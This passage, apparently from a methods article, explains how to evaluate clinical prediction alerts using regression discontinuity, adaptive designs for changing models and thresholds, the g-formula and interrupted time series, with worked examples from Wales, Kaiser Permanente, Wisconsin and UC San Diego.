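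Neither study tests whether the Epic index is better than a simpler score. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six warning scores at seven Yale hospitals and found that the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs, outperformed the Epic index. The same huddle might work just as well if a simpler score triggered it.

### Kidney alerts across Wales

Wales introduced alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in 2014 and 2015. The alerts use a fixed rule rather than machine learning. The laboratory's software issues an alert if creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, rises by 50% within seven days or by 26 micromoles per litre within 48 hours.

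In *Effects of nationwide alerting for acute kidney injury* (medRxiv preprint, October 2025), Xie, Geldsetzer and colleagues studied patients on either side of the 50% threshold. Their records covered 3.1 million adults, with 861,494 emergency hospital admissions and 354,505 blood tests in the community after discharge. For hospital patients, they used the first creatinine test of the admission, and they excluded anyone with signs of kidney injury in the previous week. These choices largely avoid the problem at Stanford, where alerts could change later scores. Laboratories also upload results directly, so nobody on the ward can move a reading across the threshold.

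Some patients below the 50% threshold still triggered an alert through the 48-hour rule, so Xie and colleagues used a fuzzy design and estimated the effect of an alert among compliers. They found no significant effect on deaths or on hospital visits:

| Outcome | Rate just below the threshold | Effect of an alert, percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Death within a year, hospital patients | 29.8% | +1.3 (−3.1 to 4.7) |
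| Death within a year, community patients | 25.3% | +2.1 (−3.4 to 6.7) |
| Emergency readmission or visit within 180 days, hospital patients | 53.0% | +0.1 (−3.8 to 4.2) |
| Emergency admission or visit within 180 days, community patients | 61.2% | +4.1 (−1.8 to 8.3) |

These intervals are much narrower than Stanford's interval for escalations, but they still include a fall of 3 percentage points in the death rate among hospital patients, which would be worthwhile for such a cheap alert.

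Xie and colleagues also measured what staff did after an alert. Treatment barely changed, which helps to explain the result, because such alerts are unlikely to save many lives. Hospitals recorded a diagnosis of kidney injury for 16% of patients just below the threshold, and alerts raised this by 5.9 percentage points (2.2 to 7.6). Tests for protein in the urine and blood pressure checks rose by about 4 points each. Prescriptions of drugs that can harm the kidneys did not fall. Among community patients, prescriptions of anti-inflammatory painkillers rose by 3.2 points (0.5 to 6.8), although with so many outcomes this may be due to chance.

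In seven of the eight Welsh health boards, the alert was a line of text below the test result with a link to guidelines. In the eighth, Cwm Taf, the laboratory also telephoned the clinical team and asked them to complete a set of recommended steps. There, alerts raised the recording of kidney injury by 12.7 points (6.2 to 14.9) and repeat creatinine tests by 9.8 points (1.9 to 15.3), but patients' kidneys recovered no better. Cwm Taf may differ from the other boards in other ways, so this comparison between types of alert is weaker than the comparison at the threshold.

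A 50% rise is part of the medical definition of acute kidney injury, so doctors might treat patients differently at that point even without an alert. Xie and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on records from before the alerts existed and found no significant jumps in outcomes. They also found no jumps in new cancer diagnoses or statin continuation, two outcomes that a kidney alert should not affect.

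*Kidney International* later published the study with two commentaries. In one, *From cutoff to causality*, Schaffer and Tomlinson (2026) argue that the design is especially useful where trials are not feasible or do not reflect ordinary practice. Kidney alerts have been tested in trials, though, with similar results on mortality. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, a US trial with 6,030 patients, found that kidney injury progressed, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 21.3% of cases with alerts and 20.9% without. In *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) pooled 13 studies and found no reduction in deaths, although kidney injury was less likely to get worse.

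The Welsh result is local to a 50% rise, so an alert reserved for patients whose creatinine has doubled might still do some good.

### Calls after discharge at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which both insures and treats its patients, uses a risk score to decide who receives follow-up calls after leaving hospital. The score comes from a logistic regression with five predictors, including illness severity and length of stay. This prediction model is much simpler than what most people mean by AI.

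Every morning at six, the software calculates each patient's risk of death or unplanned readmission within 30 days. Patients with a risk of at least 25% on the day of discharge enter the Transitions Program, where case managers phone them and coordinate their care. Those with a risk of at least 45% are supposed to receive more intensive phone support. Kaiser set both thresholds based on how many staff were available. This helps a discontinuity study because doctors have no medical reason to treat patients differently at exactly 25%.

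Marafino, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions*, analysed 411,507 discharges from 21 hospitals after the programme began. The software assigned 80,424 of them to follow-up. At the 25% threshold, assignment reduced readmissions by 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 3.2) and deaths by 0.7 points (0.0 to 1.4). A second analysis compared changes over time in higher-risk and lower-risk patients. It found a similar reduction in readmissions, 2.5 points (2.0 to 3.1), but no change in deaths.

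The readmission finding is fairly convincing. Both methods support it, and the threshold estimate was significant in 11 of the 21 hospitals when each was analysed separately. The finding on deaths is much weaker because its interval only just excludes zero and the second method did not reproduce it. However, the second method covers everyone above 25%, so both results could be right if only patients near the threshold benefit.

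Among assigned patients with tracking data, 35.7% enrolled. Clinicians manually referred 1.3% of patients below the threshold, and fewer than half of those enrolled. If enrolment jumps by about 35 percentage points at the threshold, the 2.7-point effect of assignment implies that the effect among compliers (patients who enrol only if assigned) should be about 2.7/0.35, or 7.7 points. Marafino and colleagues' fuzzy estimate is only 3.8 points (2.5 to 5.1), and their fuzzy estimate for deaths, 0.6 points, is smaller than the effect of assignment. Dividing an effect by a proportion cannot make it smaller, so the fuzzy analysis must have used different patients or a different bandwidth, perhaps because tracking data were available only for discharges from July 2017. The effect of assignment is therefore the safer estimate.

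At the 45% threshold, readmissions fell by a further 1.2 points, but the interval included zero (−2.6 to 0.1). Patients on both sides of this threshold receive the programme, so the comparison tests only the value of extra calls and cannot show whether the programme works for the sickest patients. There were also hardly any extra calls, with 5.8 contacts per enrolled patient above the threshold and 5.6 below it. The comparison over time provides better evidence about high-risk patients, and it found no significant reduction in their readmissions (odds ratio 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.06).

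Kaiser later tested the programme in a 2022 randomised trial of 9,959 patients below the 25% threshold, whom a second model had picked as most likely to benefit (*Expanding care coordination in an integrated health system through causal machine learning*). Readmission rates were 7.7% with the programme and 8.2% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The benefit at 25% is therefore a poor guide to the benefit for patients at much lower risk.

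### A flag with no instructions

A flag on a test result can change care substantially, even without instructions on how to respond. The University of Michigan's laboratories use a simple rule to mark a prostate-specific antigen (PSA) result as abnormal if it exceeds a limit for the patient's age, such as 3.5 nanograms per millilitre for men in their fifties. The hospital does not tell doctors what to do about a flagged result.

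*Abnormal Flagging of Prostate Specific Antigen Screening Tests* (Lewicki, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 38,042 screening tests, 1,041 of them flagged. At the threshold for flagging, a flag multiplied the odds of a referral to a urologist by 10 (95% confidence interval 7.5 to 13.5) and the odds of a prostate scan or biopsy by almost 14 (8.8 to 21.6). The estimated risk of cancer did not jump at the threshold, so men with nearly identical risks received very different care. The study did not examine whether the flagged men benefited.

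This contrasts sharply with Wales. Doctors who see an abnormal cancer test feel strong pressure to act, and referral is an obvious next step. A hospital doctor who sees a kidney alert may already know the patient is ill and may have no obvious treatment to add.

### Which tools suit the design

For a discontinuity study, how the hospital applies a tool matters more than whether the tool uses machine learning. The design works best when each patient has one score that staff cannot have influenced by responding to the tool. Kaiser's score fits well because the programme starts only after the patient has gone home. The first creatinine test of an admission is nearly as good. A deterioration alert is harder to study because it has to monitor the patient continually. A hospital could make the evaluation cleaner by acting only on a score from a fixed hour each morning, but a patient who deteriorated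 at noon might then wait until the next day for help.

The threshold must also be the one that staff actually use, and it should trigger only the action under study. Cattaneo and Titiunik note that guidance on the D-dimer test typically recommended a scan above 500 nanograms per millilitre, but some hospitals used 460 or 470. An analyst who assumed 500 everywhere would put some patients on the wrong side of their hospital's threshold. Occasional overrides, like those at Kaiser, are a minor problem if the hospital records them.

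Finally, crossing the threshold should lead to a defined action that leaves a record. Otherwise, researchers can still estimate the effect of the alert, but they will struggle to explain a null result. A case manager's call is easy to count, while a huddle that may or may not lead to treatment is much harder to interpret. Stanford did at least record whether staff completed the huddle.

These requirements exclude much of clinical AI. Note-writing software gives patients no score, and a language model that comments on every treatment plan has no threshold to compare across. Image-reading software would qualify if, for example, a hospital sent every scan above a certain score to a second radiologist, but not if the software only marked suspicious areas for the first radiologist to consider.

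Even a suitable tool's threshold may change during the study. *Effectiveness of an Emergency Department–Based Machine Learning Clinical Decision Support Tool*, a protocol for a study of fall prevention in older adults, handles such changes by grouping patients by arrival date.

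## When the model or the threshold changes during the study

Hospitals often change an alert while researchers are studying it. A vendor may release a new version of the model, or managers may raise the threshold because staff are receiving too many alerts. An ordinary discontinuity analysis assumes that every patient faced the same rule. If a hospital raises the threshold from 60 to 70 halfway through a study, patients who score 65 trigger an alert in the first half but not in the second. An analyst who uses 60 throughout will find only about half of the alert's true effect, because half of the patients just above 60 never triggered one.

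That mistake is easy to correct if the hospital recorded the date of the change. Interference, in which one patient's treatment affects another patient's treatment or outcome, is harder to correct. Suppose an alert fires when the predicted risk of death is at least 25%. Patients with a certain pattern of test results have a 30% risk without the alert and a 24% risk with it. The original model estimates their risk at 30%, so they trigger the alert and some survive because of it. The hospital then retrains the model on recent outcomes without accounting for the alerts. The new version estimates the risk of similar patients at 24%, so they no longer trigger the alert that would have lowered their risk.

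Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, describe the same problem in a sepsis model that prompts early treatment, and call it feedback loop failure. The failure harms patients and complicates the evaluation. Different people now receive a predicted risk of 25%, so the study can no longer estimate an average effect for a single group at the threshold. The usual formulas for confidence intervals also assume that patients are independent, which is no longer true.

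### Why the reason for the change matters

A change that follows a fixed schedule, such as a vendor's annual release, need not cause interference, because the rule depends on the date and not on what happened to earlier patients. The analyst can subtract the threshold in force at the time from each patient's score, so that zero marks the threshold for everyone, and then run the standard analysis on the re-centred scores. The result is an average of the effects at the old and new thresholds, which may differ from the effect at the current threshold. But if the vendor trained the new version on the hospital's own outcomes, that version depends on earlier patients even though its release date does not.

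Managers may also move a threshold to match the number of patients a service can handle. If they set it using only the distribution of risk scores, it depends on which patients arrived earlier but not on how staff treated them. If they use referral counts instead, earlier alerts affect later ones, because each alert can lead to a referral and referrals help push the threshold up. Limited capacity can also affect outcomes when the threshold stays the same. A patient who takes a clinic's last appointment this month makes the next patient wait longer.

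Retraining a model on outcomes usually creates the most complicated links between patients. Treatment changes the outcomes, and retraining on those outcomes can change every later patient's score, including scores far from the threshold.

### Grouping patients by arrival date

The University of Wisconsin's falls tool estimates the risk that an emergency patient aged 65 or over will return because of a fall within six months. When a clinician prepares to discharge a patient whose risk is above a threshold, an alert recommends referral to a mobility and falls clinic. *Dashboarding to Monitor Machine-Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support Interventions* explains that the clinic could take about five referrals a week, so managers adjusted the threshold based on the number of emergency patients and the referral rate.

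The study's 2023 protocol, *Effectiveness of an Emergency Department–Based Machine Learning Clinical Decision Support Tool*, groups patients by arrival date and compares flagged patients only with unflagged patients from the same period. If the threshold is 0.30 in one period and 0.35 in the next, a patient who scores 0.32 would be flagged in the first period but not in the second, and the analysis never directly compares two such patients. Within each period, the threshold is fixed before patients arrive, so no patient can affect whether another triggers an alert. Grouping also keeps differences between periods, such as an icy winter with more falls, out of the comparison.

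The remedy works only if the periods match the dates when the threshold changed. The protocol's power calculation uses twelve periods of eight weeks, but the team reviewed the tool at weekly meetings, so a change could easily fall in the middle of a period. The analyst should therefore start a new group whenever the threshold changes.

A more basic problem in the early results is that few referred patients booked an appointment. By the end of April 2023, the tool had flagged 1,326 visits at two emergency departments, and clinicians made referrals after about 30% of them. Of the 339 patients referred, 45 had booked an appointment (13%, which the protocol rounds to 15%). By contrast, the clinic estimates that 80% of patients referred from elsewhere attend.

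About three in every 100 flagged visits therefore led to a booking. Suppose a quarter of those patients would otherwise have fallen, and the clinic prevented all of those falls. The tool would then prevent less than one fall per 100 flagged visits, but the power calculation assumed ten. The researchers have since rewritten the information given to patients, and they hope that talking with a clinician will help some patients who never reach the clinic. Even so, the study can measure its primary outcome, completed referrals, much better than it can detect an effect on falls.

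The Wisconsin team does not appear to have published any results on falls. The study's registry record, *Effectiveness of an Automated Falls-Risk Screening and Referral Tool*, still listed it as recruiting in February 2026, with 30,000 planned patients and completion expected that August. According to the protocol, the team would add a third emergency department in September 2023, but FindATrial's *Evaluating a tool to screen older adults for fall risks* lists the site in Rockford, Illinois, as not yet recruiting.

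### Scoring each patient with every version

If a hospital updates its model or threshold often, each period between updates contains too few patients to analyse separately. Odeh-Couvertier and Zayas-Cabán, whose work grew out of the falls study, propose an adaptive regression discontinuity design that combines data from all periods. It uses what they call counterfactual risks, the scores each patient would have received under every version of the model and threshold.

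Suppose a hospital uses version 1 of a model until the end of June and version 2 from July, both with a threshold of 60. A patient who arrives in August scores 63 on version 1 and exactly 60 on version 2. To estimate the alert's effect on such patients, the analyst needs outcomes for similar people with and without an alert. Whether those people triggered one depends on when they arrived:

| Version 1 score | Version 2 score | Arrived before July | Arrived from July |
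|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | Just above 60 | Alert | Alert |
| 63 | Just below 60 | Alert | No alert |
| 57 | Just above 60 | No alert | Alert |
| 57 | Just below 60 | No alert | No alert |

Everyone who scored 63 before July triggered an alert, so these earlier patients help to show what happens to people like the August patient when there is an alert. To estimate what happens without an alert, the analyst has to use patients who arrived from July onward and scored just below 60 on version 2. If a patient scores 57 on version 1 and 60 on version 2, patients who scored 57 before July help to show what happens without an alert.

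To state the method precisely, number the patients in order of arrival. Let Rᵢ be patient i's score minus the threshold in force at the time, so that the alert fires when Rᵢ is zero or more. The estimand is the average effect for a patient in position i with re-centred score r:

βᵢ(r) = E[Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0) | Rᵢ = r]

Setting r to zero gives the effect at the current threshold. This is the same local effect as in an ordinary discontinuity design, except that it can differ between threshold positions as the rule changes.

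Now let R(k, j) be the re-centred score that patient k would have received under the model and threshold used for patient j. Patient k's risk profile, Pₖ, is the list of these scores under every rule up to patient i's:

Pₖ = [R(k, 1), R(k, 2), …, R(k, i)]

The method relies on two main assumptions about these profiles. The first, which extends the usual continuity assumption, is that average outcomes with and without the alert change gradually as any score in the profile changes.

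The second assumption is that the analyst can compute every score in the profile from the recorded data. If a patient arrived after the hospital built a given version, the analyst can simply run that patient's record through it. This is harder if the patient's own data helped to train the version, because the exact calculation requires knowing how the version would have turned out if patients i and k had swapped places. In practice, Odeh-Couvertier and Zayas-Cabán use the version the hospital actually had and assume that one patient makes a negligible difference to it. Even this requires the hospital to keep every version in working order, which may be impossible if a vendor controls the software.

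Under these assumptions, the identification theorem shows how to recover a missing potential outcome from the observed outcomes of earlier patients:

E[Yᵢ(a) | Pᵢ = p] = lim(ε↓0) E[Yₖ | Pₖ = p + εd]

Here a is 1 for the alert and 0 for no alert, p is a risk profile, and d is the direction from which patient k's profile approaches p. a must match the treatment that patient k received, so it is 1 if k's own score in profile p is above zero, or is exactly zero and approached from above, and 0 otherwise. In words, patient i's average outcome with an alert equals the average observed outcome of patients with almost the same profile who triggered one. Patient i's average outcome without an alert equals the average observed outcome of patients with almost the same profile who did not trigger one.

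The proof has three steps:

1. Continuity allows the analyst to replace patients who have exactly profile p with patients whose profiles are very close to it.
2. The design treats all patients as random draws from the same population, so swapping patient i with patient k leaves the average unchanged.
3. Patient k's profile includes the score that k actually received, which determines whether k triggered an alert. The observed outcome is therefore the potential outcome that the analyst needs.

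The swap in the second step is the most doubtful part of the argument. It requires that patients who arrive in January and August come from the same population and respond to treatment in the same way, but hospitals often update a model because their patients or their care have changed. In the two-version example, part of the estimate comes from comparing patients who triggered an alert before July with similar patients who arrived later and did not trigger one. If mortality fell over the summer for an unrelated reason, the later patients would do better and the alert would look less effective than it was. A standard analysis within each period avoids this problem because it compares patients who arrived at about the same time.

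The design also assumes that one patient's alert cannot affect another patient's outcome. It allows for interference through the model and the threshold, but not through a shared waiting list. That is a serious limitation for a tool like the falls alert, which refers patients to a clinic with few appointments.

### The three-step estimator

A profile may contain thousands of scores, but they usually carry little separate information. If a hospital updates its model once and keeps the threshold fixed, each profile contains at most two different numbers. The estimator takes advantage of this:

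1. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the patient's score under the current version, whether the alert fired, and a short summary of the patient's scores under older versions. The regression has separate curves for patients with and without an alert.
2. Use the regression to predict each patient's outcome with an alert and without one.
3. Average the differences between the two predictions, giving more weight to patients whose current-version scores are close to the threshold.

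The summary in step 1 comes from principal component analysis, a standard method for replacing many correlated numbers with a few. Before applying it, the analyst removes the part of each older score that the current score already predicts. The weights in step 3 are proportional to

exp(−(R(k, i) − r)² / 2h²)

where h is the bandwidth. In their simulations, Odeh-Couvertier and Zayas-Cabán set h to 0.02. A patient whose predicted risk is 2 percentage points from the threshold then has 61% of the maximum weight, and a patient 4 points away has 14%.

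These weights make the final average local, but the regression in step 1 uses patients across the full range of scores, so the estimate depends more on the shape of the fitted curves than it would in local linear regression.

### How the method performed in simulations

Odeh-Couvertier and Zayas-Cabán tested the method on simulated programmes to prevent heart disease and stroke. They drew patients' characteristics from a US health survey and calculated a standard ten-year risk score for each patient. In the simulations with a moving threshold, the threshold was 10% for the first 400 patients and then changed after every 100 patients. Each estimate below comes from one simulated study and applies to the rule used for the 3,000th patient.

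| What changed | Outcome | Estimate (95% confidence interval) | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, to refer 30% of patients | Proportion attending a preventive visit | 0.240 (0.193 to 0.288) | 0.247 |
| Threshold, in a trial of a new drug | Change in cholesterol, mg/dL | −2.035 (−3.063 to −1.006) | −1.742 |
| Threshold, to reach a target level of benefit | Change in cholesterol, mg/dL | −2.954 (−3.902 to −2.007) | −2.696 |
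| Model, recalibrated on outcomes | Proportion with a cardiovascular event | 0.132 (0.039 to 0.225) | 0.090 |
| Model, revised to exclude race and gender | Proportion with a cardiovascular event | 0.128 (0.034 to 0.221) | 0.090 |

The method did well when only the threshold moved. In the first simulation the threshold settled at about 18%, and the estimated effect on attendance was within one percentage point of the truth. The estimates were less accurate when the model changed. After recalibration, the estimate was nearly half as large again as the true effect, although the confidence interval included the truth. (Both effects on cardiovascular events are increases because the simulated treatment was harmful.)

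The researchers repeated each simulation 2,000 times to reduce the effect of chance. Their estimator had less bias and a lower mean squared error than four alternatives: the raw difference between treated and untreated patients, a regression on patients' characteristics, a weighting method meant to make the two groups similar, and a combination of regression and weighting. These are fairly weak comparisons. Weighting works best when similar patients receive different treatments, which a strict threshold mostly prevents.

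The comparison did not include a standard discontinuity estimator with re-centred scores, the obvious alternative for most analysts, so it is unclear whether the extra complexity improves the estimate.

The simulated conditions also suited the method. Patients came from the same population throughout, and their outcomes depended only on treatment, chance and their score under the original model, one of the scores used in the regression. The simulations included no seasonal variation, staffing changes or appointment shortages. Odeh-Couvertier and Zayas-Cabán have not yet shown that the method works on real hospital data.

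They regard 3,000 patients as enough for stable results, but this depends on the size of the effect. The interval for the recalibrated model extends more than 9 percentage points on each side of the estimate, so a study with that precision would probably miss the 6-point fall in mortality among alerted patients on the hypothetical ward.

### How often to update

Changing the threshold lets the analyst compare treated and untreated patients with the same predicted risk, which is impossible with a fixed threshold. If the threshold rises from 10% to 15%, a patient with a predicted risk of 12% receives treatment before the change, and a similar patient goes untreated after it.

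But a hospital that updates too early or too often may be responding to chance. After only 50 patients, two or three unexpected deaths could shift the model noticeably. One patient could also strongly influence later versions, which would undermine the assumption that each patient's influence is negligible. Odeh-Couvertier and Zayas-Cabán therefore recommend a warm-up period without updates, a limit on how often updates occur, and smaller changes between versions. In their recalibration simulation, the original coefficients still had 93% of the weight after 400 patients and 63% after 3,000. They also advise simulating a study before starting it, and have published code for doing so.

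Infrequent updates also leave more patients under each version. A large health system that changes its model once a year could probably analyse each version separately with the standard method, without assuming that patients and care stayed the same from year to year.

### Comparing one version history with another

A hospital that has updated its model may also want to know whether its patients as a whole did better than they would have with the old version. Fosset and colleagues suggest the parametric g-formula, which uses regression models to predict average outcomes under different courses of treatment. In their example, a hospital introduces version 1.0 of a sepsis model in January and replaces it with version 1.1 in June. The estimand is the difference in 30-day mortality between keeping version 1.0 throughout and switching to version 1.1 in June, as the hospital did.

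In its simplest form, the g-formula predicts the outcome for each type of patient and then averages over the mix of patients:

average outcome under version v = sum over patient types of (share of patients × average outcome of that type under v)

Suppose 20% of patients are severely ill before June. Under version 1.0, 30% of them die, compared with 5% of other patients, so overall mortality is 10%. From June, 40% of patients are severely ill. Under version 1.1, 27% of these patients die, and mortality among the others remains 5%, so overall mortality is 13.8%. A simple before-and-after comparison suggests that the update increased deaths. But with the later mix of patients, version 1.0 would have produced a mortality of

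0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%

The update therefore appears to have reduced mortality by 1.2 percentage points.

A real analysis is more complicated because, as at Stanford, an alert can change a patient's later scores. The analyst fits regressions for each step, including how vital signs change, how staff respond and who dies. The analyst then uses these regressions to simulate the same patients twice, once with version 1.0 throughout and once with the actual sequence, and compares average mortality.

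Fosset and colleagues advise against the method if those regressions fit poorly or if there are too many changing variables for the number of patients. The analyst must also have recorded every important difference between the periods that affects outcomes. In the numerical example, the calculation would fail if severely ill patients after June were sicker than those before in a way the records did not show. Each version also needs enough patients of every type. Nobody used version 1.0 after June, so the prediction for those months relies entirely on earlier patients. The g-formula, which Fosset and colleagues present as a solution to trends over time, can remove only the trends that the recorded variables capture.

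The method cannot separate the effect of an update from the effect of a simultaneous change in care. Barton, Maru and colleagues (2024), in *Academic Detailing as a Health Information Technology Implementation Method*, describe such an overlap with the Wisconsin falls tool. In November 2020, before the period covered by the study protocol, the hospital made the alert a "hard stop", which clinicians had to respond to before they could continue. The researchers were also coaching clinicians, some of whom wrongly believed they should refer only patients who had come in because of a fall.

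If the hospital had introduced a new model on the same day as the hard stop, clinicians would have been forced to respond to the alert for every patient scored by the new model and for none scored by the old one. Including the hard stop in the regression would not separate their effects, because it would coincide exactly with the version number. The g-formula would attribute the combined effect to the new model, even if the hard stop had produced all of it. If the hospital introduced the two changes a few months apart, at least some patients would experience one without the other.

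## Comparing outcomes before and after a tool is switched on

Hospitals often change other things when they first launch a tool, just as they do when they update one. In the simplest evaluation, the analyst ignores these other changes and subtracts the average outcome over some months before the launch from the average over some months after. This method can be used for any tool, including note-writing software and image readers that have no threshold. The difference equals the tool's effect only if the average would have stayed the same without the tool.

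### Why outcomes change without the tool

Deaths from sepsis may already be falling because doctors treat it better each year. A hospital that launches a sepsis alert in April and stops counting in September compares summer patients with winter ones. The mix of patients can also shift, as it probably did in the RWJBarnabas evaluation. Managers who buy an alert usually also train staff and rewrite protocols, which might help patients even without the alert.

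The timing of the purchase can create a false benefit too. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 sepsis patients a year and their underlying risk of death stays at 10%. Chance alone will push the recorded rate to 11.5% or higher in about one year out of 17. If managers respond to such a year by buying an alert, the rate will probably return to about 10% the next year, and the alert will appear to have saved 15 lives. This is called regression to the mean, and it affects any comparison that starts from an unusually bad period.

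### Fitting a trend on each side of the launch

An interrupted time series replaces the two averages with a series of measurements, usually monthly. The analyst projects the trend before the launch forward and compares it with what happened afterwards. The standard method is segmented regression, which fits one straight line before the launch and another after it:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Xₜ + β₃(t − L)Xₜ + eₜ

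Here Yₜ is the outcome in month t, L is the last month before the launch, and Xₜ is 0 up to month L and 1 afterwards. The coefficients have these meanings:

- β₀ is the level of the outcome at the start of the series.
- β₁ is the monthly change before the launch, which the analyst assumes would have continued.
- β₂ is the sudden jump at the launch.
- β₃ is the change in the monthly trend after the launch.

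The last term, eₜ, is the random variation around the lines. The estimated effect k months after the launch is β₂ + β₃k.

Suppose sepsis mortality starts at 12% and falls by 0.1 percentage points a month for two years. After month 12, the hospital switches on an alert that has no effect. Mortality averages 11.35% over the first 12 months and 10.15% over the next 12, so in a simple before-and-after comparison the alert would appear to have prevented 1.2 deaths per 100 patients. Segmented regression would correctly estimate the existing monthly trend (β₁) as −0.1, and both the immediate change (β₂) and the change in trend (β₃) as zero. If the alert had instead cut mortality by 0.5 points at once, the simple comparison would show a fall of 1.7 points, while β₂ would be −0.5.

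Readers should check how a study counts time in the last term. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) prints the equation with t in place of t − L and describes β₂ as the change in level after the intervention, which is correct only if time in that term starts at the launch. If the alert causes no jump but makes mortality fall by an extra 0.05 points a month after month 12, counting time from the start of the study gives a β₂ of +0.6, which looks like a sudden increase in deaths. *The effect of generic market entry on antibiotic prescriptions*, a study of prescription rates in the United States, uses the safer form, which counts time from the intervention.

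Researchers should also decide before looking at the data whether they expect a jump, a change in trend or both, and how soon. Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn that choosing the best-fitting pattern afterwards makes analysts more likely to mistake a chance fluctuation for an effect. A sepsis alert could plausibly change care within days, but an effect that depends on nurses learning to trust it would build up slowly.

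### Season, autocorrelation and the number of months

The regression still assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else happened at the launch. Analysts can adjust for season by adding a term for each calendar month or smooth waves that repeat every year. They can also add terms for other recorded changes, such as the number of patients with influenza.

A less obvious problem is autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other. An outbreak that raises deaths in January will often raise them in February too, so the second month adds less information than a fresh, independent one would. If the correlation between neighbouring months is ρ and fades steadily as months get further apart, n months carry about as much information about the average as

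n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent months. With a correlation of 0.4, 24 months are worth about 10, and an analysis that ignores this will give a margin of error about a third too small. Lopez Bernal and colleagues report that adjusting for season often removes most of the autocorrelation in health data, but they advise analysts to check what remains and correct for it.

The number of months of data a study needs depends on how much the outcome varies, how large the effect is and how evenly the months fall on either side of the launch. A series that covers only one winter cannot separate the effect of winter from anything else that happened then. But very old data can mislead if the trend has changed since. The best way to choose the number of months is to simulate the study in advance and see how often it would detect an effect of a realistic size.

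Their worked example is a strong series that evaluates Italy's January 2005 ban on smoking in public places. It covers 59 months in Sicily, with 600 to 1,100 hospital admissions for acute coronary events each month. Admissions fell by 11% at the ban. After adjustment for season and for extra variation between months, the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 5% to a fall of 16%. Few hospitals evaluating an AI tool have this many months of data or this many events per month.

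### What a control series adds

A control series tracks an outcome that the tool should not affect but that other changes would. For a sepsis alert, it might be mortality among heart attack patients in the same emergency department. If sepsis mortality falls 1.2 points below its projected trend and heart attack mortality falls 0.8 points below its own, better staffing may explain most of the improvement. The alert's estimated effect is then the difference, 0.4 points, provided that staffing affects both groups equally. Another hospital's sepsis patients may be a closer match, if that hospital has not yet adopted the tool.

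A control cannot account for a change that affects only sepsis patients, such as a new sepsis protocol. The tool also must not affect the control. If nurses who respond to sepsis alerts also become quicker to notice heart attacks, subtracting the control's improvement will remove part of the alert's real benefit.

Hospitals can also switch the tool off. If the outcome then returns to its earlier trend, the change at launch is much less likely to have been a coincidence. The outcome may not return fully even if the tool caused the change, because staff may keep some habits they learned from the tool.

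### Forecasting the months without the tool

Segmented regression projects a straight line, but a hospital's trend may bend. Bayesian structural time series, a more flexible method, treats the evaluation as a forecasting problem. Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, developed this version at Google to measure the effect of advertising campaigns. In its basic form:

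yₜ = μₜ + sₜ + βxₜ + εₜ

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + δₜ + noise

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + noise

The outcome yₜ consists of an underlying level μₜ, a seasonal part sₜ, a part that follows one or more control series xₜ, and random error. The level rises or falls by the slope δₜ each month, and the slope itself can drift. The evaluation has three steps:

1. Fit the model to the months before the launch.
2. Put in the values that the control series took after the launch, and simulate many possible paths for the outcome without the tool.
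3. Subtract these paths from what actually happened. Their average gives the estimated effect, and their spread gives its uncertainty.

The method is Bayesian because it starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and updates them with the data. It also gives each candidate control series some probability of being irrelevant and averages over the possible sets of controls, so the analyst does not have to pick one.

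Forecasts become less certain the further ahead they go because the level and slope can drift. In a simulated example with a real effect, the interval for the total effect included zero after about five months. Brodersen and colleagues call control series that received no treatment "critical" to accurate forecasts because these series reflect unmeasured influences they share with the outcome; without them, the method can only extrapolate from the outcome's past values.

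### The COMPOSER sepsis alert

The University of California San Diego used this method to evaluate COMPOSER, a deep-learning model that estimates the risk of sepsis within the next four hours. When the score passes a threshold and a nurse opens the patient's chart, an alert shows the main factors behind the score. The nurse can report that there is no sign of infection, that treatment is already under way, or that they will notify a doctor immediately. Nurses chose the last option for about 55% of alerts.

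The sepsis alert went live in two emergency departments on 7 December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. Its statistical model used monthly data and adjusted for age, sex, severity, other illnesses, COVID-19, patient volume, hospital site and season.

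| Measure | Before | Forecast without the alert (95% interval) | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% (9.8 to 13.0) | 9.5% |
| Full set of recommended sepsis steps | 48.3% | 48.4% (45.5 to 51.0) | 53.4% |
| Antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 82.8% (81.3 to 84.4) | 84.6% |
| Recommended fluids on time | 54.2% | 53.9% (48.9 to 58.8) | 59.3% |
| Transfer to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% (30.7 to 34.2) | 31.8% |

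The main estimate is that the alert lowered mortality by 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), saving 22 lives in five months. Recorded mortality fell by only 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points come from the forecast that mortality would have risen without the alert. A simple comparison of the two periods gives an interval from a fall of about 2.7 points to a rise of 1.1, so the claim that the alert saved lives depends on the forecast.

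Some rise was reasonable to expect because the months after the launch ran from December to April, and Boussina and colleagues cite evidence that sepsis patients do worse in winter. But the earlier data cover only one full winter and part of another, both during the COVID-19 pandemic, so they are a weak basis for estimating a normal winter's effect. Both departments switched on the alert together, so the study had no comparison data from a department without it to show how bad the winter of 2022–23 was elsewhere.

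The interval is probably too narrow as well. If 11.4% of such patients die on average, chance alone would make the rate in a group of 1,152 vary by about 1.8 points in either direction, but the published forecast has a margin of only 1.6 points. Adjusting for patients' characteristics can remove some of the chance variation, but that margin still leaves almost no room for uncertainty about the season or the trend.

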